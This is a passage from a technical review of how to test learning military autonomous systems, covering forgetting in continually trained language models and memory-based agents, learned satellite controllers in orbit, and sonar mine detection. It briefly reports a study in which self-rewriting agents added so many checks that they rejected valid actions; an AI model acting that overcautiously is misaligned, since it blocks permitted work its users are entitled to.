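Much of the recent research concerns large language models, which developers keep training to add skills or update knowledge. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, warns that each round of training can erode the results of earlier rounds and recommends measuring forgetting over the whole series. According to *Thomson* (2026), large models usually forget by slowly losing particular abilities, which is harder to detect than the sudden collapse seen in earlier, smaller networks. A sonar classifier is small by these standards, so its testers should look for both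 gradual loss and sudden collapse.

The severity of forgetting varies widely. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) found that updating six models with newer text changed their average scores on 13 general tests by no more than 0.01. The main exception was a test of common-sense reasoning, on which the model family that had learned the most new facts lost the most. By contrast, *Made in Hungary* (2026) compared three open models with versions adapted to Hungarian and found some loss on nearly every test.

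Training methods that appear to prevent forgetting in one setting may not prevent it in another. Several studies had reported that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting than training on labelled examples. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) found catastrophic forgetting with both methods in models that handle images and text. *Mind the Domain Gap* (2026) found that the advantage of reinforcement learning depended strongly on the subject of the later training. If a naval system keeps its earlier skills after learning in an estuary, that is therefore only weak evidence that it would keep them after learning under ice.

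Many current agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks) keep the model's parameters frozen and learn by storing notes, past cases or procedures. This accumulated state can also cause forgetting. *PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight memory systems built around the same frozen model. On programming tasks, each system gained some relevant experience, then worked through a long series of other tasks and was repeatedly retested on the original one. When most of the intervening tasks were unhelpful, all eight systems ended below their earlier level, one by 14 points. Even when most were helpful, five declined.

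In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied agents that rewrite their own procedures. When GPT-5.1 rewrote the procedures to adapt agents to complex customer-service tasks, the agents then completed 42% of simple tasks. When the rewriting also had to preserve key features of the original procedure, they completed 53% of the simple tasks and did better on the complex ones too. Without that requirement, the agents had added so many checks that they sometimes rejected valid actions. A mine-hunting vehicle could similarly slow down if it kept adding reasons to make a second pass.

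### A protocol for testing what the system has learned

The experiments suggest that testers should repeat a fixed set of tests, called probes, throughout the system's life, and switch learning off while they run them. Otherwise the vehicle learns from the test images, and later scores partly reflect practice. The safest way to prevent this is to copy the parameters and stored memory, test the copy and then delete it. For a system that adapts within seconds, testers should also let a second copy learn during the probe, because an ability that looks lost with learning off may return almost at once with it on.

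The probe set should include rare but important conditions more often than the vehicle meets them at sea. Suppose moored mines, which float on a cable above the seabed, make up 1% of the images. If a classifier forgot them completely, its overall score would fall by at most one percentage point. Using 100 images of each type and scoring each type separately would make the loss clear.

These images must also stay out of training. Engineers often reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new data, a method called replay. *Replay on Demand* (2026) measures forgetting on examples excluded from both training and replay, since a model may still do well on the replayed examples after losing the wider ability. It also measures task performance directly, because a change in the error that training minimises does not always match a change in what the model can do.

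Testers should then vary the order of experience. In a preliminary experiment, Yang and colleagues gave four agents the same 50 tasks in two orders. The agent with the best average in one order came last in the other. In their controlled sequences, the most recent experience had the strongest effect. Since a team can test only a few orders, it should include some that are likely to do harm, such as a long period among boulders just before a test with mines that resemble them. Repeating each order several times separates its effect from chance differences between learning runs.

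Finally, testers need to compare the learning system with a frozen copy. Suppose the vehicle finds 80% of dummy mines in spring and 84% in autumn. If a copy frozen in spring finds 88% in the same autumn trials because the water is quieter, learning has lowered the vehicle's autumn detection rate by four percentage points, despite the apparent improvement since spring. If the frozen copy finds only 70%, learning has raised the rate by 14 points.

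*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) builds this comparison into its main metric, called gain. Each AI system is run once with its accumulated experience and once without, and the gain is the difference between the two results. One of the six tasks resembles military signals work. The system receives 90 scans of a radio band and must map all the channels in use, including those whose transmitters stay silent for long periods. Without memory, it can report only the signals in the current scan.

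Across the six tasks, the best system achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement over the same system without memory. It simply kept the full record of its experience available to the model, and outperformed several purpose-built memory systems. These results come from early 2026 models, and newer ones may do better.

A gain can look large because the system performs badly without memory. One configuration gained 18% by this measure but scored only 3.5% on a scale that compared every system with the same reference. Testers should report the absolute score next to the gain. An absolute score alone is no better a measure of learning. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), the best of 17 configurations completed 47.7% of the levels in a series of linked office tasks, but that rate reflects both what the agent learned along the way and what its model could already do.

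The frozen copy's results also vary by chance. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) averages five runs without memory to get a steadier baseline. At sea, a team could run the frozen classifier on the learning vehicle's recorded sonar with little extra effort. As with the learning copy described earlier, however, only one of the two would direct the search. Letting each direct its own search of the same area would remove that limit but take more time at sea.

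### Scripted stages and continuous change

These tests use stages set in advance. At sea, the seabed can change from sand to rock over a few hundred metres, earlier conditions return without warning, and no signal marks the start of a new task. A system may do well in a test partly because the stages are long and orderly. The DARPA programme found some evidence of this when HRL's system received the same amount of experience in shorter, shuffled blocks. Its average fell on four of the five metrics, although most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

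Test sequences are also short. Asawa and colleagues' sequences contain tens of problems, while a vehicle may meet thousands of contacts in a season. Tests this short could easily miss slow forgetting.

When conditions change continuously, testers can add a row to the score table at regular intervals, such as every 100 contacts, instead of after each stage. The table then has no score from just after the vehicle learned a condition, so they need another reference, such as the approved release's score. They can also record a season of sonar data and play it to several fresh copies of the system, in the original order and in others. This keeps the gradual changes, but not the effect of the vehicle's own choices on what it encounters next.

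Scripted sequences are still worth running because nobody can repeat a season at sea with one condition removed. If open-water performance falls after a real deployment, the estuary, the marine life or a faulty sensor could be the cause. A scripted sequence can separate these causes, and the recordings can then show whether the same loss occurs under more natural conditions.

A fixed set of probes can also miss new faults, whichever sequence the testers use. Abbass, Harvey and Yaxley (2018), in *Lifelong Testing of Smart Autonomous Systems*, point out that learning can both remove acceptable behaviour and create behaviour that breaks a rule. Old probes are good at finding lost abilities, but a new fault may appear in a situation that no probe covers. Abbass and colleagues propose watchdog programs that keep generating situations and query the system about what it would do, without letting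 it act. They describe a design but report no trial of it, and they acknowledge that finding situations that reveal faults may take a great deal of computation.

Porter and colleagues went further in 2020 and advised the Department of Defense not to pursue learning during operations for now. They argued that constant change would require constant testing, and that machines learned too slowly to justify it. They cited game-playing programs from OpenAI that needed 10,000 years of simulated play to reach a skill that typically takes a person 10,000 hours. They preferred to save new experience from the field and use it for periodic retraining. The argument about speed is weaker now that agents with memory can improve after a few dozen examples, but testers still need to keep checking for lost abilities.

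## Testing in low Earth orbit

Satellite operators have to run every test by radio, during the few minutes when the satellite is above a ground station, with whatever power and computing it has to spare. They also cannot control most of the conditions that affect the result. By contrast, a ship's crew can run a set of probes on an underwater vehicle while it sits on deck.

### Orbital conditions as test factors

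Even 500 kilometres up, there is enough air to slow satellites and lower their orbits. The density of that air depends on solar activity, which peaks about every 11 years. A controller that learned to hold a satellite's altitude in a year of low solar activity has therefore been trained on only part of the range of air densities it will encounter.

Radiation can corrupt stored data, stop a component until someone restarts it, or destroy it. If it alters a model's parameters, the satellite is no longer running the model that was tested, even though no one has retrained it. Such faults are rare, so a short flight provides little evidence about them. *Learning in Orbit* (Lupu, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a small satellite on which the California Institute of Technology and the Aerospace Corporation ran experiments for about a year. Before launch, engineers tested seven storage drives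 in a proton beam. They estimated that the drive model they chose would stop working about once every two years in orbit and had a 10% chance of permanent failure within two years. After a year in orbit, a check of every file found no corruption. But the drive had been switched on for only about 45 hours, and at the estimated rate the chance of even one stoppage in that time was about 0.3%, so the clean record neither supports nor contradicts the estimate.

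Light and temperature change within each orbit. This satellite circled the Earth every 94 minutes and spent about 30% of that time in shadow. Its thermal camera produced streaked images, probably because the Sun crossed the frame as the satellite turned. The satellite also passed over any one place at nearly the same local solar time, so a team that tested only above one ground station would have seen similar lighting every time.

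Short ground contacts can limit which parts of a system are tested in orbit. InnoCube, a German research satellite, carried a learned controller with two parts. One drove the reaction wheels, whose spin turns the satellite, and the other used magnetic coils to remove the momentum that builds up in the wheels. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) report in *LeLaR* that a test of the coils needed more than 2,000 seconds (about 33 minutes), but a ground pass lasted 12 minutes at most. The team therefore tested only the wheel controller. Later experiments could run without supervision, but only for 15 minutes, which was still too short to test the coil controller.

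### The storm of May 2024

On 10 May 2024, the largest geomagnetic storm in more than 20 years reached the Earth. Charged particles from the Sun heated the upper atmosphere, which expanded. Parker and Linares (2024), in *Satellite Drag Analysis During the May 2024 Gannon Geomagnetic Storm*, used an atmospheric model to estimate that air density 400 kilometres up rose as much as sixfold in 12 hours. One satellite they tracked was sinking by 38 metres a day before the storm and by 180 during it.

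During the storm, the *ap* index, the usual measure of geomagnetic activity, reached its maximum of 400. Forecasts made up to three days ahead underestimated the initial rise by 100 to 300 points, and the newest forecast was far too high when the storm had mostly passed. A learned controller using these forecasts would have received values that were far too low and then far too high within about two days.

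Scoring a controller would also have been difficult because public tracking data for the sinking satellite became less frequent just as it was losing height fastest. Testers also need to know how high a satellite would have been without the storm. *The Gannon Storm* (2026) estimates this for four satellites by extrapolating their altitude to the end of the storm, then compares the estimate with the measured altitude. The extrapolation serves the same purpose as the frozen copy in a test of learning. *Loss of 12 Starlink Satellites Due to Pre-conditioning of Intense Space Weather* (2024) attributes the early re-entry of 12 satellites partly to solar activity in the days before the storm, so a test record should cover those days too.

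The storm also disrupted satellite traffic. In the quiet days before it, about 300 of the nearly 10,000 active satellites in low orbit were manoeuvring. Afterwards, nearly half of all the active satellites manoeuvred at once, mostly SpaceX's Starlink satellites, which correct their orbits automatically. Operators normally predict possible collisions up to seven days ahead, and the unplanned manoeuvres made many of those predictions useless.

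Testers cannot schedule a severe magnetic storm, and a two-year test flight could easily miss one, so they need to simulate it. *Satellite orbital drag during magnetic storms* (Oliveira and Zesta, 2019) found that the errors of one atmospheric density model were generally largest in the strongest storms. Simulations should therefore replay measurements from real storms and also include densities well above the model's estimate.

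### Simulation and flight computers on the ground

Simulation is the cheapest way to test and the only one that lets testers run thousands of trials. The US Naval Research Laboratory used it to train a small neural network to steer Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 centimetres across that uses electric fans to fly inside the International Space Station. The laboratory did all the training on the ground, using reinforcement learning in 10,000 simulated environments at a time.

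*Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of a robot's learned controller in simulation. A trial succeeded if the robot ended within 10 centimetres and 20 degrees of its target. A version trained on the full range of manoeuvres from the start succeeded in about 10% of trials. A version that practised on gradually harder tasks succeeded in 92%, and in 89% when the robot's mass varied from almost nothing to double the normal value. A third, trained with wider variation in mass, did slightly better but never flew. Repeating the trials with different random numbers changed the rates by less than one percentage point. The success rates in the simulator were therefore precise, but the repeated trials did not test how closely the simulator matched the station.

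The learned controller was also compared with the standard one in a second simulator, which ran NASA's Astrobee software. At normal mass, the standard controller ended closer to the target. With 7 of the robot's 9 kilograms removed, the standard controller oscillated, while the learned one still reached its goal. Simulation suits this kind of test because removing that much mass from the real robot would be impractical.

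A simulator may also leave out the computer itself. Hardware-in-the-loop testing, which connects real flight hardware to simulated inputs, can reveal problems with timing, memory and power. *SAT-Edge-Agent* (2026) uses this method for an AI agent that manages image-recognition software on a satellite. Lupu's team found a serious fault on a ground copy of its hardware. The engineers had first tested the power supply by running matrix multiplication continuously, which used more power on average than the flight program. When they ran the real training program, the computer lost power after about 30 seconds because training caused very brief surges in current that the multiplication had not. Reducing the computer's power setting from 20 to 15 watts solved the problem.

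### Air-bearing tables, drones and the space station

An air-bearing table lets a robot float on a thin film of air over a very flat surface. On NASA's table, a granite square two metres across, Astrobee can slide in two directions and turn about one axis. In orbit it can move in three directions and turn about three axes, so the table cannot test vertical movement or tumbling. The learned controller moved the robot 30 centimetres forward on the table. The robot drifted sideways and turned slightly, as it had in simulation, but stayed within the limits for success. The test also confirmed that the network could run on the robot's own computer.

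Drones can move in all three directions, which made them useful in the spacecraft inspection experiment described earlier. However, a drone must constantly push against gravity and is slowed by the air, while a spacecraft keeps coasting when its thrusters stop. In Wach and colleagues' terms, the table tests nearly the same system in a different environment, while a drone test changes both the system and the environment. Drones are therefore better suited to testing cameras and decision software than to testing fine thruster control.

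A learned controller flew the Astrobee robot on the International Space Station on 27 May 2025. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports eight manoeuvres in about seven minutes, including an undocking, two rotations and two attempts to dock. During the first docking attempt, the position error exceeded a set limit, and the software switched to the standard controller, which held the robot still. The team suspects that the robot misjudged its position, but could not determine the cause from the data. The second attempt succeeded, even though the radio link dropped out.

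The flight is good evidence that a controller trained in simulation can work in weightlessness and that the fallback works. It provides almost no evidence of how reliably the robot docks, since one success in two attempts is consistent with nearly any success rate. The published comparison with the standard controller is also weak, because it compares the learned controller's real flight with an ideal simulated run of the standard one. Conditions inside the station also differ from those in open space, since Astrobee's fans push against cabin air at a comfortable temperature and the crew can recover a robot that fails.

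### The learned controller on InnoCube

A dedicated satellite is usually the most realistic setting, and among the most expensive. InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite that the University of Würzburg developed with the Technical University of Berlin, launched in January 2025. Djebko and colleagues trained its controller entirely on the ground, and the controller first rotated the satellite on 30 October 2025. The operators had tightened the safety limits after launch, so the team retrained the controller on the ground and uploaded a new version for the main tests in December.

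In one of those tests, the satellite repeated the same turn every two minutes. The table shows how many seconds the satellite took to settle within one degree of the target on every axis. It leaves out the first turn, which started from a different position.

| Turn | Learned controller, simulation | Learned controller, orbit | Standard controller, orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 92 | Did not settle |
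| 3 | 38 | 66 | 66 |
| 4 | 36 | 44 | Did not settle |
| 5 | 38 | 96 | 72 |
| 6 | 38 | 74 | 74 |
| 7 | 36 | 44 | Did not settle |

In orbit, the learned controller settled every time, but took 69 seconds on average, compared with 37 in simulation. The spread in settling times also grew, from 2 seconds to 52. The reaction wheels are a likely cause, because at low speeds they sometimes failed to respond to commands for several seconds, and the simulation did not include this behaviour. The simulation predicted the final accuracy quite well but the settling time badly. Settling time may matter more than accuracy for a satellite that must photograph a target during a short pass.

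The results do not show that the learned controller is better in general. The engineers had designed the standard controller for tasks that allowed errors of 17 degrees or more, and had not adjusted it since launch. The learned controller had been trained to meet the one-degree limit. With a limit of 1.8 degrees, the standard controller settled in all seven turns. When it met the one-degree limit, it was at least as fast as the learned one.

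Ground truth was also limited because InnoCube has no star tracker, a camera that measures a satellite's direction from the positions of the stars. The team calculated direction from the gyroscopes, which measure rotation, and the controller used the same readings. Gyroscope drift would therefore cause the same error in both the controller and its evaluation. The team accepted this because it wanted to compare control performance, not absolute pointing. A military tester checking whether a camera points at the right place would need an independent measurement.

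Djebko and colleagues chose not to add the wheels' real behaviour to the simulation because they wanted to show that the controller could cope without this addition. That was reasonable for a demonstration, but a programme that expects to release more versions should add it, so that the next version is tested against the known faults on the ground first.

### Models that learned in orbit

Astrobee and InnoCube carried models that did not change in flight, but a few satellites have carried models that learned in flight. The European Space Agency (ESA) launched OPS-SAT, a small satellite for software experiments, in December 2019. *OPS-SAT Spacecraft Autonomy with TensorFlow Lite, Unsupervised Learning, and Online Machine Learning* (Labrèche, Evans and colleagues, 2022) describes how the satellite itself trained models to help protect its camera lens from direct sunlight. The best reported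 model reached a balanced accuracy of 89%, which is the average of its success rates on the two classes, and an F1 score of 95%, which combines precision and recall for one class. Judging by the two figures, this class was much more common than the other, so the balanced accuracy is the better guide to the model's performance.

OPS-SAT's work was unusual for its time because engineers generally trained spacecraft models on the ground (ESA, 2022). OPS-SAT completed its last orbit on 22 May 2024, according to Mission Control, a Canadian company that had run an experiment on it. By then, a satellite of the Italian company D-Orbit had also trained a cloud-detection model on board. In late 2025 Starcloud, a company backed by Nvidia, trained a small language model on a powerful graphics processor in orbit.

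Lupu and colleagues trained a model on board a satellite and later used it to keep the satellite's camera pointed at the Moon. The satellite photographed the Moon, people on the ground marked the Moon's outline in 40 images, and the operators sent those labels back up. The satellite then trained the model for about 13 minutes. The model's final score was above 0.9, on a scale where 1 means that the predicted and true outlines match exactly.

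This was closer to retraining on board than to online learning, because each training session ended before the model went into use and people supplied the labels. The team set aside only eight images for testing, 20% of the total. The model had a single task, so the flights provide no evidence about forgetting.

The pointing tests show how easily testers could credit learning with an improvement that had another cause. The average error was 168 pixels on 10 December 2025, rose to 580 on 9 January 2026 and fell to 7 on 26 January. All the January runs used the same trained parameters, and the error fell because the engineers fixed two ordinary faults. They had accidentally set the control gain to 2, which made the satellite turn twice as far as it should, and the software had been working from old camera frames.

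Training on board also saves radio time. The labels took up 172 kilobytes, compared with 6.5 megabytes for a full set of parameters. But operators who send only labels don't automatically get a copy of the resulting model. Repeating the training on the ground may produce a slightly different one, so testers should download the new parameters, or at least a digital fingerprint of them, before they score the satellite's model.

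### One model on many satellites

Operators of a constellation usually want to load the same model on every satellite. Evidence from one satellite then applies to the others, but they also share any fault in the model. Suppose each of 200 satellites has a 1% chance of a disabling fault. If the faults are independent, the operator will lose two satellites on average. If the fault lies in the shared model, there is a 99% chance of losing none and a 1% chance of losing all 200. The average loss is the same, but an army that relies on the constellation for communications could manage without two satellites but not without all 200.

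A behaviour that works correctly on each satellite can still cause trouble when many satellites share it. During the May 2024 storm, raising the orbit was a sensible response for any one satellite, but thousands doing it together caused difficulty. A trial with one satellite cannot reveal this effect, and a trial with ten may not. Planners need to simulate the whole constellation and its neighbours, including satellites that run other operators' software.

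Staged release limits the damage from a bad update. The operator loads the new model on a few satellites, compares them with others that keep the old one, and expands the release only if the results are acceptable. In an invented example, a new model has a fault that appears on average once every 50 satellite-days.

| Satellites with the new model for a week | Chance of seeing the fault |
|---|---|
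| 1 | 13% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 50 | 99.9% |

These figures assume that the fault appears at random. If it appears only in a severe storm, three quiet weeks will not reveal it at any stage. The first group should therefore include old and new satellites, at different altitudes and in different lighting, but none whose loss would leave a gap in coverage. The team should also run the model on recorded storm data. If the update corrects a weakness that an enemy is already exploiting, staging leaves most of the constellation exposed until the last stage.

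Every satellite also needs a way to return to the old version of its software. On the satellite that Lupu and colleagues used, the flight computer starts from a protected copy of its basic software and returns to it if an update fails. InnoCube can store several versions of its neural network and switch between them on command. An automatic return like the one on the first satellite works when software crashes, but it will not be triggered by a model that runs normally and points the camera at the wrong place. The operator must therefore decide in advance which drop in performance requires a return to the old version.

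If each satellite learns separately, a single bad update no longer reaches all of them, but the operator has 200 models to track through testing. Their errors may still coincide, because a storm affects the whole constellation on the same day and 200 copies of one update rule could all learn the same wrong lesson from it. Satellites can also train one model jointly by exchanging what they have learned. *PAseos Simulates the Environment for Operating multiple Spacecraft* (2023) simulated this method and found that the timing of radio contacts and periods in shadow directly affected the model's accuracy. Testers should therefore vary the contact schedule as well as the training data.

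### Military test ranges in space

A military operator also needs to know how a satellite behaves when an enemy jams it, dazzles its sensors or approaches it. The US armed forces have few places to test this. The latest official account is the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026) from the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E. Its chapter *Test and Evaluation Resources* calls for realistic stand-ins for enemy spacecraft in low, medium and geostationary orbits. It also asks for sensors in orbit and on the ground to record what happens in a test, and for a range that can command its own satellites.

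The office wants chambers that reproduce conditions in space to replace or supplement orbital tests involving lasers, high-power microwaves and physical attacks. This makes sense because destroying a satellite in orbit would scatter debris among other satellites. But a chamber cannot reproduce a long period of learning in a changing orbit, so it can replace only part of the trial for an adaptive satellite.

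The previous year's edition of DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* described a National Space Test and Training Complex, still in development, that would link satellites with laboratories and outdoor ranges. It also reported that the Space Force's training command and its test unit, Space Delta 12, lacked experienced testers and money for adequate operational testing. The 2026 chapter does not name the complex and again lists experienced staff and funding among the Space Force's needs.

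Both chapters focus mainly on realistic threats and better measurements, which any satellite test needs. Neither explains how a range would handle a satellite whose model changes between visits. Such a range would have to repeat the same encounter months apart, with the stand-in at a similar distance and in similar light, and keep the earlier model for comparison. Planning for this while the range is still under development would be easier than adding it later.

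## Testing under water and underground

Testers at sea can usually recover the vehicle after a run, but they can seldom repeat a trial exactly, because the water, the seabed and the vehicle's estimate of its own position vary between runs.

### How conditions change a result

Sound travels through the sea at about 1,500 metres per second. Near 10°C, its speed rises by roughly 3.5 metres per second for each degree of warming, 1.3 for each extra gram of salt per kilogram of water, and 1.6 for each 100 metres of depth. Sound bends towards water in which it travels more slowly, so when the surface is warmer than the water below, it bends downwards and can leave a zone near the surface that the sonar hardly reaches. A detection range measured in winter may therefore not hold in summer at the same site. Sonar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return. If the software uses 1,500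 metres per second but the true speed in a cold estuary is 1,470, an object 75 metres away appears 1.5 metres too far away.

Soft sediment can bury a mine, and rocks cast acoustic shadows that resemble those of mines. *SCTD 3.0* (Zhang, 2026) describes more than 10,000 sonar images collected over mud, sand, gravel and rock. With a 240-kilohertz sonar, a standard detector scored 0.981 out of 1 for cones that resonate strongly, as metal ones tend to, but only 0.423 for spheres. Zhang partly attributes the low score to spheres sinking into rippled sand. The sonar matters too. A detector trained on 450-kilohertz images scored 0.665 for the resonant cones, although it had only 31 examples of them.

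Clutter mainly affects the number of false alarms. In Steiniger's *Transformers and Ensembles for Object Detection in Sidescan Sonar Images*, one detector found 99.5% of the objects but raised 178 false alarms per image. Adding a second network to classify its detections cut the false alarms to 33 per image, but also lowered the detection rate to 94.8%. A crew that had used the detector only over clean sand would not expect to have to check so many false alarms among rocks.

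Currents push a vehicle off course, so its sensors detect objects from different angles, and they move the sand that covers or exposes a mine. The Defense Innovation Unit treats moored mines and mines on the seabed as separate detection problems in a call for ways to neutralise mines in narrow channels with strong currents. A test with dummy mines only on the seabed therefore provides little evidence of how well a system detects moored mines.

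Navigation error can distort the scoring itself. A submerged vehicle receives no satellite signals, so it estimates its position from its speed and heading, and the error grows until it surfaces or gets a fix from an acoustic beacon. If the error grows by 0.5% of the distance travelled, it reaches 50 metres after 10 kilometres. Testers who accept only reports within 10 metres of a dummy would then count many correct detections as misses. If they widen the radius to 50 metres, they start to credit false alarms as detections. With λ false alarms per square kilometre, scattered at random, the chance that at least one falls within r kilometres of a dummy is

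P = 1 − exp(−λπr²)

On a rocky seabed with 200 false alarms per square kilometre, the chance that at least one falls within the scoring radius of a dummy mine is 6% for a radius of 10 metres and 79% for 50 metres. With the 50-metre radius, a detector that missed every dummy could therefore receive credit for about four-fifths of them. Dugelay (2019) of NATO's maritime research centre notes that later phases of a mine hunt rely on the position of each contact, so position errors also affect the rest of the mission.

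Acoustic links are slow. At 1,000 bits per second, a vehicle would need more than five minutes to send one uncompressed image of 200 by 200 pixels. If the support ship stays close during a trial and the vehicle surfaces often, the crew can correct the labels assigned by the vehicle's classifier. The classifier would get no such corrections at a site where the vehicle has to stay submerged and silent.

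Results can differ between two passes over the same seabed. In *How reliable is an embedding of the seabed?*, Horsley, Pizarro and colleagues (2026) used a 2012 survey of a Norwegian coral reef in which overlapping passes imaged 12,686 patches more than once. They trained a simple classifier on the output of a frozen image model, and it separated coral from other seabed well, with an AUC of 0.93. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) But its decisions on two images of the same patch agreed little more than independent decisions of the same accuracy would have. On a scale where 1 is full agreement, they scored 0.38, against 0.31 for independent decisions, and the uncertainty range around 0.38 included 0.31.

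This could be a problem for a mine-hunting vehicle that keeps a map of old contacts, because it has to recognise the same object on a later pass. The two images of a patch typically differed in position by about 2 metres, which may explain some of the disagreement.

### Sonar recognition at unfamiliar sites

The closest public test to a real mine hunt comes from the Polish Naval Academy. In *Comparative Evaluation of Deep Object Detection Architectures for Automatic Target Recognition*, Powarzyński, Sigiel and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,066 image patches from five missions by underwater vehicles and withheld two complete missions. The score measures both whether a detector finds an object and how tightly it draws a box around it. The best score was 0.614 on one withheld mission and 0.084 on the other.

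A navy choosing a detector from tests on data from the five training missions would have picked a third one, Faster R-CNN, which did not score highest on either withheld mission. The study can't show which condition caused the low score, since the seabed, depth, vehicle and direction of approach could all vary between missions. Each detector was also trained only once, so chance may have affected the ranking. Because the same three dummy mines appeared throughout, the test did not measure how well the detectors find new types of mine.

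*BenthicDINO* (2026) shows how much a result can depend on the choice of site. Its model learned from about a million sonar images of the Catalan coast. A second network then learned to outline shipwrecks at some sites in Lake Huron and was tested on 13 others. The overlap between the predicted and true outlines, again on a scale up to 1, averaged 0.423 but ranged from 0.002 at one wreck to 0.729 at another.

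The average was 0.651 at the five sites deeper than 40 metres and 0.280 at the eight shallower ones. The paper attributes the difference to the Catalan images, which contain few tall objects that cast long shadows. That may be part of the reason. But two of the other models also did worse at the shallow sites, falling from 0.551 to 0.380 and from 0.525 to 0.340, so the shallow wrecks are probably harder for any model.

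Simulation can separate causes that a sea trial mixes together. *Evaluation of a Machine Learning Approach for Underwater Target Classification* (Kuijf, van Heteren and colleagues, 2024) simulated long-range sonar in many environments and withheld one condition at a time from training. The table gives the AUC for the paper's best type of network.

| Withheld condition | No local data | General training plus local data | Local data only |
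|---|---|---|---|
| Summer sound-speed profile, shallow water | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Medium sand | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Depth of 100 metres | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Depth of 1,500 metres | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Local data usually helped, but at 1,500 metres the network did slightly better without it, so testers should check each local update rather than assume it is an improvement. The simulation was also simple, with hollow steel spheres as targets and solid granite spheres as clutter. The steel spheres were at random depths, while the granite ones were always a metre above the seabed, so the network may have learned to tell them apart partly by position.

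Some sonar results look good only because the test data resemble the training data. In *UniqueShip*, Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026) studied passive sonar software that recognises ships by their noise. They compared random splits of the data with splits in which no ship appeared in both training and test data. With separate ships, accuracy fell from 89% to 42% on one popular dataset, and from 83% to 67% for their best model on a subset of their own recordings covering 3,175 ships. All these recordings come from the same Canadian strait, so they can't show how much more accuracy the model would lose in other waters.

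A program can also score well by recognizing the recording site and equipment rather than the ship. In *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise* (2026), a program that matches recordings of the same ship had an AUC of 0.857 on one collection when that collection was mixed with another. About 0.30 of that came from the shared recording site and equipment. The remaining 0.56 or so is only slightly better than guessing, which gives 0.5.

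Changing the objects a detector must find can affect its performance as much as changing the location. In *Expect the Unexpected*, Guerneve and Mignotte trained one detector on mines and another on a wide range of man-made objects. On 40 real images of varied objects, the mine detector's detection rate was on average 30% lower than the general detector's. They acknowledge that the general detector raises more false alarms on rocky seabeds. Both work for SeeByte, which develops such software.

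### The cost of ground truth

Someone has to look at each contact to confirm what a detector found. Detector A in the earlier mine search flagged about 110 contacts, which a dive team checking eight a day would need two weeks to inspect. Finding the mines that the detector missed would take far longer, because the divers would have to search the whole area. Testers therefore plant dummy mines at known positions. They need to survey the area beforehand to map the objects already there, and again afterwards to confirm that the dummies have not moved or sunk into the sediment.

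Even the sonar images are slow to collect. Zhang notes that a high-resolution survey often yields only a few dozen usable images a day, because the sonar must move slowly and very steadily. Collection for *SCTD 3.0* has taken more than three years.

Most studies therefore rely on very few real objects. Steiniger's test set contained 167 images of rocks but only 12 of tyres, 22 of cylinders and 10 of wrecks, and some of these images showed the same object from different angles.

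Planted objects can also make a trial too easy. A new dummy is clean and lies on top of the sand, while a mine that has been in place for a year may be half buried and covered in marine growth. Crews tend to lay dummies on smooth seabeds, where they are easier to recover, and often in straight lines, a pattern that a learning system could pick up. If the navy reuses the same few dummies every year, a model may learn the marks on them. But a dummy made of the wrong material may return a weaker echo than a real mine, so the trial would understate the detection rate.

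Simulated mines cost less than physical ones and testers can place them anywhere, but Blanford and Williams warn in *Understanding Model Fidelity for Training Synthetic Aperture Sonar Image Classifiers* that training on unrealistic simulations may worsen results on real data. A project funded by the US defence research programme SERDP-ESTCP had better results, correctly classifying nearly 70% of the real munitions data it had left out of training. That accuracy is encouraging for research but too low for clearing a channel.

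### Project AMMO

The US Navy's Project AMMO deals with unfamiliar sites by retraining models faster. Latent AI, one of the contractors, quotes Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit as saying that the seabed in the Red Sea looks different from the seabed off Hawaii. According to ExecutiveBiz, five companies won prototype agreements in autumn 2022 and later moved into production. Their tools track, modify and redeploy the models that underwater vehicles use to recognise targets.

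Defense Daily puts the reduction in update time from six months to a few days, mentioned earlier, at 97%. Domino's *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs* gives different figures, with retraining cut from 12 months to six days and deployment to the vehicles from six months to six days. It is unclear whether the two periods overlap. If they do not, a complete update would take 12 days.

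There appears to be no public account of the tests a new model had to pass before it went onto a vehicle. The published figures show how quickly models were updated, but not the detection or false-alarm rates before and after an update. They also leave out how many sites and mine types the tests covered, whether the new model still recognised the old mines, and who could reject it. Domino says the project met strict accreditation requirements, but not whether these covered detection or only software security. The Navy may have good reasons to keep detection rates secret, since an enemy could use them to choose its mines, but it could still publish the test procedure without the scores.

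The project also included monitoring. Fiddler AI's *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%* acknowledges that the Navy had found it hard to monitor its models after deployment. Without good monitoring, faster retraining may not help much, because the Navy would not know when a model needed it. The companies have an interest in presenting the project as a success.

### The DARPA Subterranean Challenge

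Underground, robots also lose satellite navigation, and rock blocks their radio links. The best-documented public trials are those of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition that ran from 2017 to 2021. Its rules make it a useful model for testers:

- **Unknown courses:** The teams had no map. According to *UAVs Beneath the Surface* (2022), separate events covered tunnels, urban spaces and caves, and the final combined all of them.
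- **Limited help:** People could handle the robots only in a staging area at the entrance. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* (2021) adds that each team usually had 30 minutes to set up, and that only one person could control the robots or see their data during a run.
- **A scored list of objects:** DARPA told teams in advance which kinds of object to look for, such as survivors and backpacks, but not where they were. To score a point, a team had to report the right kind of object within 5 metres of its true position.
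- **A limit on guesses:** The final had 40 objects and allowed 45 reports in 60 minutes, according to *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022). A team that reported every doubtful object would soon have run out.
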